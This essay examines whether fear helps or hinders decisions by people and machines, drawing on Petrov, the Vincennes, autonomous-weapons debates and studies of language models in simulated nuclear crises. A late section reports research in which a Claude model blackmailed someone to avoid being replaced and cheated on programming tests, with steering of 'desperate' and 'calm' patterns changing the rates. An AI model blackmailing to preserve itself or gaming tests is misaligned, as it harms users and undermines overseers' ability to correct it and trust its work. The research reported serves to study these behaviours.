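Joe Wiggins (2026), in *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, thinks people react too little to the risk from AI. He imagines a new kind of nuclear power that would provide cheap energy but have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within 50 years. Most people would refuse it, he says, yet similar warnings about AI cause little alarm. He attributes this to the affect heuristic: nuclear power makes people think of bombs and meltdowns, while AI helps them with everyday tasks and its danger seems abstract.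 Wiggins leaves aside whether the 10 per cent estimate is reasonable, so his argument shows only that people's calm is no better as evidence than other people's fear, not that they ought to be more afraid.

The forecasts do little to settle the matter. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports that nine expert forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 per cent, while a larger group put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. The two groups were predicting somewhat different things, but the philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom the newspaper interviewed, takes the wide range as a sign that nobody knows. She considers the lower estimates more plausible. Although the forecasts don't alarm her, she objects that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions,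 which is the kind of moral complaint that Roeser thinks experts overlook.

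## Machine speed and fear in military decisions

Véliz complains that AI puts most of the risk of decisions on people who don't make them, as happens to people who live near a military target. Many who object to machines making military decisions say that machines decide too fast and feel nothing. These two objections often appear together but call for different remedies.

Speed and the absence of fear are separate concerns about using machines in military decisions. A frightened sentry may fire at a noise in the dark in under a second, while software that feels nothing may take all night to rank a list of targets. Fear can hurry a decision, but it can also make a person reluctant, as when the fire officer can't bring herself to send a crew up the staircase. A delay helps if the concern is that a machine acts before anyone can check it. But a delay doesn't make anyone reluctant, because a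 person can wait an hour and then order an attack without misgivings.

### A five-second halt

Delay doesn't require emotion, as the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010 showed. That afternoon, share prices fell steeply within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. An investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, first bought many of the contracts, then sold them, and finally passed them back and forth among themselves. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster while prices collapsed.

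At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, following a fixed rule that did not depend on anyone being afraid. According to the official report (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010), selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* adds that the firm's program went on selling until 2:51, as prices rose. The regulators concluded that a halt gives traders time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset (quoted in Misunderstood Finance, 2010).

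One crash isn't enough to show that the halt caused the recovery, since prices might have turned anyway. CME Group (2010) credits the halt with the rally, but it was praising its own system. The halt also covered only the futures contracts. A second crisis began at about the same time in individual shares, partly because many firms' own systems had stopped trading when prices moved too fast. A halt can calm a market when it stops everyone, but these separate pauses made things worse by leaving few buyers, and some shares changed hands for a penny.

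Armed forces can use the same remedy wherever a delay does little harm. If software proposes bombing a warehouse, the strike can wait an hour while someone checks who is inside. But a ship may have only about half a minute to respond after a supersonic missile appears over the horizon, and a pause long enough for reflection would use all of it.

### What Petrov felt and what he worked out

People who want a human in charge of nuclear weapons often cite Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker when early-warning satellites reported one American missile, and then four more. He correctly judged the alarm false; sunlight reflecting off clouds had set it off. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* says he broke his instructions by not reporting the launches to his superiors. But according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision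 as 50/50* (2015), based on an interview with him, he told his commander that the system was giving false information.

His reasons were mostly inferences. The National Security Archive quotes his remark that people who start a war "don't start it with only five missiles". WGBH (2017) reports that his training had led him to expect an all-out attack, and that he did not fully trust the fairly new satellite system. Physics Today adds that ground-based radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

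He also described having "a funny feeling" in his gut and feeling as if he were sitting in a hot frying pan. He knew he had only to reach for the phone to his commanders, but he couldn't move. His team was close to panic, and he thought that if panic set in, "it's all over". A film about him shows him dreading the responsibility for a nuclear war, but he told his interviewer that he hadn't had time to think about that because he had to decide how reliable the computer was.

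His gut feeling and his inference may have been the same thing. Five missiles did not fit the pattern he knew, just as the hot, quiet kitchen did not fit the fire lieutenant's. The fear seems to have been separate, and he treated it as a danger in itself. Perhaps freezing gave him time to think before he picked up the phone, but he doesn't claim that it did.

Some invented numbers show how far the inference could go alone. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, that 1 attack in 100 would begin with only five missiles, and that the new system gave a false alarm of this kind once in 1,000 nights. The odds of a real attack, given the alarm, would then be

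(1/100,000 × 1/100) ÷ (1/1,000) = 1/10,000.

Even if bad relations between the two countries had made an attack 100 times more likely, the odds of one would have been only 1 in 100, while Petrov put them at 50/50. A program that did this calculation would have put the odds far lower than he did and dismissed the alarm.

The satellite computer had no such program. The case supports the argument for human judgment because Petrov used a reason that his instructions left out. He needed knowledge of the system, a second source of evidence and the nerve to disobey, but he did not obviously need fear. The case is also famous because it ended well, and an officer who was just as unsure but dismissed a real attack would be remembered differently. Petrov also could not have launched anything himself, because his superiors would still have had to decide.

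### The Vincennes and the fearless robot

Fear hurried a military decision on 3 July 1988. The American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from an Iranian airport and flew towards it. Crew members reported that the aircraft was a fighter, descending and gaining speed, but the ship's computers recorded that it was climbing. About seven minutes after it took off, the captain fired two missiles and destroyed Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigation found that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. The crew had expected an attack and fitted what they saw to that expectation. They had reason to be afraid, because an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

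Fear can make people hold back or attack, depending on which seems more dangerous. In hindsight, Petrov's safest course seemed to be to do nothing for a few minutes, whereas the captain of the Vincennes believed that waiting might get his crew killed.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin uses the Vincennes in his case for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argues that a soldier who sees a man reach into his coat may shoot out of fear of dying. A robot has no such fear and can be replaced, so it can wait until the man has drawn a weapon, or move closer to look, even if it is destroyed as a result. Arkin also thinks a robot would not get angry or bend evidence to fit an expected attack. He has proposed giving it a variable he calls guilt, which rises when an attack does more damage than predicted.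 As the variable rises, the robot gradually loses the use of its weapons.

He argues that a lack of fear, usually a complaint against machines, lets them be patient. This argument works best when a robot has only itself to lose. An automated system defending the Vincennes would have had several hundred sailors to protect, so its designers would have had to decide, as the captain did, how long to wait when waiting could lose the crew. An army that values its robots, or wants to win quickly, can also program them to shoot first.

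Machines can also misidentify threats. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. The crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that the system's criteria for recognising that type of missile were too broad. The crew accepted a wrong classification from the computers, whereas in 1988 frightened people misread correct computer data. These two cases cannot show which type of error is more common, but the 2003 case shows that fear is not the only cause of misidentification.

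### Reluctance to kill

In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch argues against Arkin that compassion restrains soldiers from killing civilians and that robots would lack it. It adds that a dictator whose troops might refuse to fire on a crowd could send robots, which would not refuse. In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings, granted that robots wouldn't kill out of revenge, panic or spite. But he thought most people are reluctant to kill and that this reluctance helps limit war. He thought states should suspend work on such weapons while they agreed on rules.

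The evidence on how soldiers behave doesn't clearly favour either side. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting them or destroying property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels. The survey relied on self-reports, so the true figure may be higher. It suggests that emotion causes some abuse of civilians, although Human Rights Watch hopes emotion will prevent it.

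The historian Christopher Browning describes a worse case in *Ordinary Men* (1992). In July 1942, a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen received orders to murder the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Their commander wept and told the older men that they could step aside. About a dozen did so at once, and others stopped during the day. Browning estimates that at least 80 per cent of the men assigned to shoot kept shooting until they had killed 1,500 people. Many were physically sick or distressed, but their horror and pity saved almost nobody.

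Browning's account also contains some of the best evidence for the other side. The men's distress worried their superiors, who afterwards gave most of the shooting to other units and used the battalion mainly to clear ghettos and load trains. The men's reluctance made enough difference that their superiors reorganised the killing to get round it. Commanders of a robot army would face no such reluctance.

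Some people do act on what they feel. While American soldiers were killing hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and a group of survivors, told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked, and had the villagers flown to safety. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators. He went to prison, and other units carried out the attack. Such refusals are rare, and they don't always come from compassion. It is also uncertain how often soldiers in ordinary combat are reluctant to fire. The American officer S. L. A. Marshall claimed in 1947 that no more than a quarter of riflemen fired at the enemy, but later historians found little evidence that he had collected the data.

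Robots without anger could reduce the atrocities that soldiers commit against orders, if the robots can tell civilians from fighters. But they would make it easier for commanders to carry out atrocities they want, because fewer people would have to agree. Which effect would be larger depends on who owns the robots, and researchers cannot determine that by studying soldiers' emotions.

Heyns also objected that someone should consider a person's life before ending it, and that a machine treats its target as an object to process. On this view, machines might kill fewer people and still wrong everyone they killed. But people using existing weapons often don't consider their targets either. An artillery crew shelling a road doesn't consider the people on it one by one. Consideration doesn't guarantee dignity either, since a soldier who hates his victim may consider him closely and degrade him.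 Heyns could consistently say that these deaths are undignified too, but that would make his objection less specific to machines. If a machine would kill ten civilians where soldiers would kill fifteen, the extra five have a strong complaint against anyone who chooses the soldiers for the sake of dignity. The objection is more persuasive when the death tolls are close. It also requires a person who considers the target, and an operator who spends a few seconds approving each name on a list gives the targets little more consideration than a machine would.

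### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. As of October 2026, they had not agreed on any binding rules. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement and is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so one state can block a result. In late 2025, more than 150 states backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject. The United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it.

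The 2025 draft would ban weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest, chiefly by requiring human judgment and control suited to the circumstances. This addresses speed and responsibility but doesn't require anyone to feel anything, so an indifferent operator with enough time and information could meet the standard. Diplomats would find it hard to write a rule requiring compassion because inspectors could not check for it.

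### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Fear of nuclear war is one explanation for why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other in a simulated crisis. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

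Each model played the leader of an invented nuclear power. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted the other side's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, described to them without numbers. For scoring, Payne gave each option a value, from −95 (complete surrender), through 0 (returning to the starting positions) and 450 (a limited nuclear strike), to 1,000 (an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres).

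Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 20 of the 21 games. In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In 76 per cent of the games, at least one side escalated to threatening the other's cities. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Eight of the 30 options involved some concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions. In a shorter article, *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) says that the models showed "little sense of horror or revulsion" at the prospect of all-out war.

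The 95% figure for nuclear use could in principle include games with no nuclear explosion. Payne counts every action valued at 450 or more as nuclear use, but two of the options above that level, at 850 and 950, are threats. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the same percentage to threats.

GPT-5.2 behaved like two different players, depending on whether the game had a deadline.

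| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) | 900 (between threatening cities and a final warning) |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 17% | 100% |

Without a deadline, it kept its word, avoided escalation and lost, while its opponents learned that they could push it safely. In one game with a 20-turn limit, it built up the same reputation for 18 turns and then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets. The simulation included random accidents that could escalate an action by one to three steps. In this game and one other, an accident turned its choice into all-out war. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

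### Whether the missing ingredient was fear

Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He also mentions other explanations, including the models' training texts, and the simulation doesn't show which is correct. No people played the same game, so nobody knows whether frightened humans would have done better. Human players might not feel the same fear anyway, because they would know that nobody would die.

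The rules favoured escalation. Whichever side took the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. Conceding meant losing territory, and the scoring did not reward settlements or count deaths. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that accidents only ever made things worse, and they caused two of the three all-out wars. Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. In one deadline scenario, the models were told that failing to act first meant certain destruction and that success required decisive nuclear action. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. However, GPT-5.2 also escalated to nuclear strikes in a deadline game about mineral rights, where its survival was not at stake.

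*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar deadline effect. Four models played 80 games in each of several versions. War broke out in 65 per cent of the ordinary games and in every game whose players knew that it would last exactly ten periods. Letting the players communicate reduced the figure to 42.5 per cent. Game theorists would expect the deadline result, because the threat of later punishment loses its force once players know when the game will end. The effect may therefore have nothing to do with a lack of emotion.

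League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran a game without a fixed list of moves for *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* When the AI players set their own aims, they found ways out of a border crisis, even after one side received new nuclear weapons. Telling that side to settle the dispute on its own terms led to nuclear strikes. The analysts ran each version only a few times and can't say which feature of their game explains why its results differed from Payne's.

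How often the same model chooses nuclear weapons can depend heavily on the task. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, what a state should do in 151 expert-written scenarios, with no score to win. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in roughly 8 to 22 per cent. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told nine models that their leaders expected them to win a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and the enemy could not retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version, including one where it was already winning.

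GPT-5.2 presumably felt no more fear in one study than in the other, so a lack of fear can't explain the difference. The different instructions and scoring are more likely causes. Payne's suggestion could still be right, since fear might have restrained a human player under every set of instructions. But the results show that a system without human fear can be restrained in some conditions, and that this restraint may disappear when someone changes the goal.

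Touchent's study hints at what restraint in machines depends on. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model than Payne's, launched in 40 per cent of the English runs in which it was already winning, and in none of the Japanese ones. In those English runs, it launched in 1 of the 13 where its reasoning used moral words such as "civilians", compared with 11 of the 17 where it did not. The prompt contained no such words. The wording and the choice may have a common cause, and neither shows whether the model had any emotion-like state. When Touchent prompted the model in English and told it which language to use for all its reasoning, it launched in 93 per cent of runs with reasoning in English and 37 per cent with reasoning in Japanese, a difference too large for its restraint to be a reliable safeguard.

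Few studies compare models with people. Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers, but they cite a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, found more agreement between model and human behavior. In hundreds of simulations, sides tended to turn to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a war, before their survival was in danger, and exercises with human players pointed to the same threshold. Keay had given the model lessons from wargames, which may explain some of the agreement.

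All of these models are now out of date. The most recent in these studies was GPT-5.5, in *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game. Losing models almost never conceded gracefully, and 28 per cent of their late messages contained threats they couldn't carry out. That fits Payne's finding about concessions, but it is hardly surprising in a game built around winning.

### Deterrence and leaders who fear

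Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect something worse in return. Leaders usually describe this in terms of fear, but the basic logic doesn't need any. Let *G* be what an attacker gains if the victim doesn't retaliate, *C* what it loses if the victim does, and *p* the probability of retaliation. An attack is worthwhile on average only if

(1 − *p*)*G* > *pC*, which means *p* < *G*/(*G* + *C*).

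If losing one's cities is 999 times as bad as winning a province is good, a chance of retaliation above 1 in 1,000 is enough to deter. An adviser that feels nothing would reach this conclusion if it gave the loss its full weight. The models in Payne's games had no such loss in their score. After one side took a nuclear action, the other reduced its level of escalation only 25 per cent of the time. This result illustrates the danger of giving a system a goal that omits the loss on which deterrence depends, and the danger would be the same with a frightened player who was told that only territory counted.

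Fear can still make the loss hard to set aside, which the formula does not do. S.M. and Elliot could describe a danger and fail to act on it, and a leader who knows the casualty estimates may likewise treat them as mere numbers. Fear can also deter a leader who thinks retaliation very unlikely, because frightened people neglect probability. Suppose a president believes that the chance is 1 in 5,000. By the formula above he should attack, but dread may stop him. Many people would be glad if it did, partly because estimates of such chances are so unreliable.

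The economist Thomas Schelling described the opposite danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Even if neither side wants a war, each may fear that the other is about to strike, and fear that the other fears the same, until both think it safer to go first. An adviser without fear might slow this escalation by pointing out, as Petrov did, that the evidence of an attack was weak. So replacing frightened advisers could make an opportunistic attack more likely and a panicked one less likely.

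Deterrence also depends on whether the threat to retaliate is believable. Once a country has lost its cities, destroying the enemy's will not bring them back, and a government that calculated calmly might decide against it. Anger and the desire for revenge help make the threat credible, because the enemy can expect survivors to retaliate even if it does them no good. A state whose advisers lacked both fear and anger might seem less dangerous to attack. Its government could respond by automating retaliation. Payne cites survey experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more believable because people have less control over them. Automation would strengthen the threat, but it would also remove anyone like Petrov who might stop it from being carried out by mistake.

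Payne told Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missile silos, but that such systems already advise human strategists. Their advice may reflect what governments say in public. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that states exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because a threat must be believed to deter anyone. Officials express more doubt in private. A model trained on the published texts would learn the threats without the doubts, much as one trained on judges' published reasons would not learn what moved the judges. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible but unestablished explanation of the simulation results.

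Advisers who can feel fear are not always cautious either. In October 1962, Kennedy's military chiefs recommended bombing Cuba and then invading it, without knowing that Soviet troops there had tactical nuclear weapons. Kennedy refused, promised not to invade, and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. No model made that kind of concession in Payne's games. Kennedy's fear probably helped, but he also needed someone to suggest the option.

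A leader with an AI adviser could be as frightened as Kennedy was and be given a worse list of options. The list might also change from one request to the next. Jensen and colleagues asked models each escalation question five times, and the models gave the same answer every time to only 43 per cent of the questions. They note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those commitments don't rule out having a machine write the list of options.

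## AI systems with emotion-like states

It may be wrong to assume that machines decide without emotion. Payne made this assumption when he suggested that the models in his nuclear games might have escalated because they lacked fear. People who want machines to replace frightened officials make it too, but they see the lack of emotion as an advantage. If an emotion has to be felt, nobody knows how to check whether a machine has one. But researchers can look for emotion-like states, which have some of the effects of an emotion whether or not the machine feels anything, and they have found some evidence of them in a commercial AI model.

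### Emotions and value functions

In a November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever described a man who stopped feeling any emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. He resembles Damasio's patients, though their emotions were weakened rather than absent. Sutskever suggested that evolution gave people emotions that shape something like a value function, and that people may need this to be effective.

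A value function, which estimates how well things will go from a given situation onwards, comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores, or rewards, for what it does. The value of a situation *s* is its expected discounted reward:

*V*(*s*) = E[*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …].

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the next step, *r*₂ the reward for the step after that, and so on. E means the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the only reward is a guaranteed 100 points on the third step, the value is 0.9² × 100 = 81.

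A system has to learn these values. In one common method, it starts with guesses and corrects them after every step:

new *V*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)].

The step leads to a new situation, *s′*, and a reward, *r*. The part in square brackets is the surprise, or how much better or worse things now look than the system predicted. The learning rate α determines how much the surprise changes the estimate.

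Suppose a robot practises rescues in simulated burning houses and scores 100 points each time it brings a child out. It values the foot of the stairs at 60 points. It climbs to a smoky landing, which it values at only 20 because few of its earlier attempts succeeded from there. It has scored nothing yet, so the surprise is

0 + 0.9 × 20 − 60 = −42.

If α is 0.1, the robot lowers the value it assigns to the foot of the stairs by 4.2 points, to 55.8. It has learned from the climb before finding out whether the rescue succeeds. Sutskever's own example is a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once that something went wrong, without finishing the game.

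A negative surprise is very different from fear. Disappointment could lower the estimate just as much, and the number doesn't indicate what the danger is. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to give machines emotion, cites the Go-playing program AlphaGo as a system with no emotional mechanism. Yet AlphaGo had a value function, a network that estimated its chance of winning from any position. If a value function were enough for emotion, AlphaGo would have had emotions, and so would many simpler programs. Sutskever makes the more modest claim that emotions shape people's value function, and he says that machine learning currently has no great analogy for them.

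He also concedes that anything a value function can do "you can do without, just more slowly". The robot could wait for the final score and still work out, after enough attempts, that the landing was a bad place to be. So if emotions help people decide only by shaping a value function, good decisions do not strictly require them. But a robot can practise a million rescues in simulation, while a fire officer may see only a few like this one in her career, too few to learn much at the slower rate. The concession therefore counts against the claim that every good decision-maker needs emotion, but is compatible with the claim that humans do.

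According to an article from IAI, a philosophy organisation, a purely rational robot would deliberate endlessly outside a simple, isolated environment, so it would need emotions to cut the deliberation short. But a time limit would also stop it deliberating, and a value function could help an unfeeling robot choose which options to examine first.

### Fear and desperation in Claude

Emotion-like states can also develop without anyone designing them. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. A language model first learns to predict human writing, which is easier if it can represent how an angry customer differs from a satisfied one. Its developers then train it to play a helpful assistant, but can't specify the assistant's behavior in every situation. Anthropic thinks the model may fill the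 gaps with what it has learned about people, including their emotional reactions.

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had the model write short stories about characters who felt each one. They fed the stories back into the model, recorded its internal activity, and identified a characteristic pattern for each emotion. They then wrote messages, identical except for the dose, in which a user claims to have taken the painkiller Tylenol and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" pattern just before the model's reply grew stronger and the "calm" pattern grew weaker. The patterns were therefore responding to the danger itself, not just to frightening words.

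The researchers tested whether such patterns affect behaviour by artificially strengthening or weakening them, which they call steering. In one set of tests, the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. An early version, which Anthropic did not release, did so 22 per cent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and steering in the opposite direction reduced it to zero. Anthropic says the released version rarely behaves like this.

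The same two patterns affected how often the model cheated on programming tasks it could not complete honestly. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Strengthening this pattern led to more cheating, and strengthening "calm" led to less. In some of the runs with added desperation, the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so a calm tone is poor evidence that nothing like emotion influenced a machine's decision.

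The blackmail tests also give some support to the view that fear is valuable. When the researchers weakened the "nervous" pattern, the model blackmailed more often, as if it had lost an inhibition. But strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model behave worse, and desperate people are often frightened. Adding more of a fear-like state to a machine would therefore not reliably make it more careful.

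This evidence covers one model and comes from the company that sells it. The patterns are mostly short-lived. When Claude writes a story, they temporarily track the character's emotions, then may return to tracking Claude's own situation. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, by Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, notes that the model represented each character's emotions separately when a text had several characters. The group considers it debatable whether people can learn anything about biological brains from these findings.

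### Representing fear and having it

Anthropic says that none of this shows whether the model feels anything. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross would accept that a machine without a body or conscious feelings could have emotions, but they think Claude has only learned to represent emotion concepts. A novelist can likewise describe a character's terror without being frightened.

Goldenberg and Gross argue that emotions have two main functions. One is to interpret a situation in light of what matters to the person, which Claude's emotion-like patterns do to some extent. The other is to reorganise how the person thinks and acts. A frightened person, for example, attends mainly to the threat and decides faster about it until the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross say Claude's patterns change what it writes without reorganising anything in this way. They also point out that human fear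 has no single consistent signature in the brain, so a consistent "afraid" pattern looks to them more like a learned concept than an emotion.

The argument about reorganisation is the stronger of the two, but its conclusion that nothing of the kind happens in Claude seems overconfident. The structure of the model's computation is fixed, but a person's brain wiring also stays much the same during a fright, while the activity passing through it changes. Researchers could measure whether the "afraid" pattern changes which parts of a message most influence Claude's answer. The argument from consistency is weaker because Anthropic extracted each pattern from many stories, which would tend to capture what the stories had in common and miss how they varied.

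The comparison with a novelist also leaves out the effect of Claude's patterns on its behavior. S.M., the patient who reached for the tarantula, understood the concept of fear, but this knowledge did little to change what she did. Claude's patterns seem to be more than knowledge about emotion and less than an emotion as Goldenberg and Gross describe it, so "emotion-like state" is a reasonable name for them.

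### Emotional wording

People who write to an AI model may also influence its moral judgments by mentioning emotions. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took 4,678 morally debatable situations from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour. They used GPT-5.1 to add a positive or negative emotion to each one without changing the action. For example, someone buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in another. Seven models then rated how acceptable the action was, from 1 to 7.

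Saim and Jiang also used sets of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For instance, a woman can reasonably expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary, but not because she has cheated on him. They gave all four claims in a set the same emotion. The last two columns of the table show how often the models then rated the unreasonable claims higher on average than the reasonable ones.

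| Model | Average change, positive emotion | Average change, negative emotion | Order reversed, positive emotion | Order reversed, negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
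| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |

One of the two smallest models had the largest average change, 1.21 points, and reversals reached 20 per cent in the other. The more capable models changed much less. Saim and Jiang leave open whether GPT-5.1's steadiness is a strength or a failure to respond to emotional cues that matter.

Some of the changes may be reasonable. Mentioning remorse tended to raise the ratings, perhaps because remorse shows that a person recognises a wrong. The American judges in the war crimes experiment may also have responded to remorse, though they had less reason to. The reversals are harder to defend, because pride or sadness doesn't make someone who cheated more deserving of dinner than someone celebrating an anniversary.

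Four people rated 100 of the situations for comparison. Positive emotions raised their average rating by 0.20 points and negative ones by 0.25. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the models' systematic shifts, but four raters are too few to establish that. Each rater also rated all three versions of a situation, so they may have noticed that only the emotion had changed and tried to be consistent, whereas the models rated each version separately.

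The experiment varied the narrator's emotion without examining the models' internals, so it is not evidence that they had emotion-like states. It shows that irrelevant emotion in a case can affect a machine's judgment, which is one of the faults people hope to avoid by replacing human judges. Sympathy did not sway GPT-4o's decision in the war crimes appeal, but that was a question of law. A developer can't assume that emotion will have as little effect when a model judges whether someone behaved badly.

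### Building them on purpose

Some researchers want to design emotion-like states deliberately. In *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, Borotschnig (2025) proposes a control system with such states but does not claim that it would feel anything. In a rescue robot built this way, a low battery might create an urge to leave the building. The robot would also search its memory for similar situations and retrieve only a good or bad tag and a suggestion such as "retreat", which together resemble a somatic marker. It would combine these with the urge to choose a general policy, turn the policy into a movement, and store the result for next time.

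Emotion-like states are attractive because they let a robot with little time or computing power quickly rule out most actions without working through their consequences. Li and colleagues describe robots that become more cautious as their batteries run down, although nobody programmed them to be anxious. They also report that a memory system that used emotional tags was right 51.1 per cent of the time on one dataset, compared with 46.1 per cent without them. These modest results show only that such signals can be useful for particular tasks.

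Others think that sufficiently capable machines will need emotion-like states or will have them anyway. Li and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who asked "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotion". They also cite Yann LeCun, who expects autonomous machines to have equivalents of emotion because they will need to measure how bad their present state is and have a component that predicts how bad things will get. That component is much like Sutskever's value function, so LeCun's forecast is plausible if an emotion doesn't have to be anything more than such a predictor.

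In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, began making a more ambitious proposal, that developers should give AI "maternal instincts". An article on the Greek news site madata.gr, *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού*, reports that he expects intelligent systems to seek survival and more control, and to get around any rules that keep them submissive. The only example he knows of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother controlled by her baby. He thinks most AI mothers would not want to remove the instinct even if they could, because they would not want people to die.

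Hinton does not know how to build such an instinct. He called the idea "the best I can do here, so far" at a talk in Toronto, according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast' Unless Robots Are Taught* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable way to make a future superintelligent system put human safety first.

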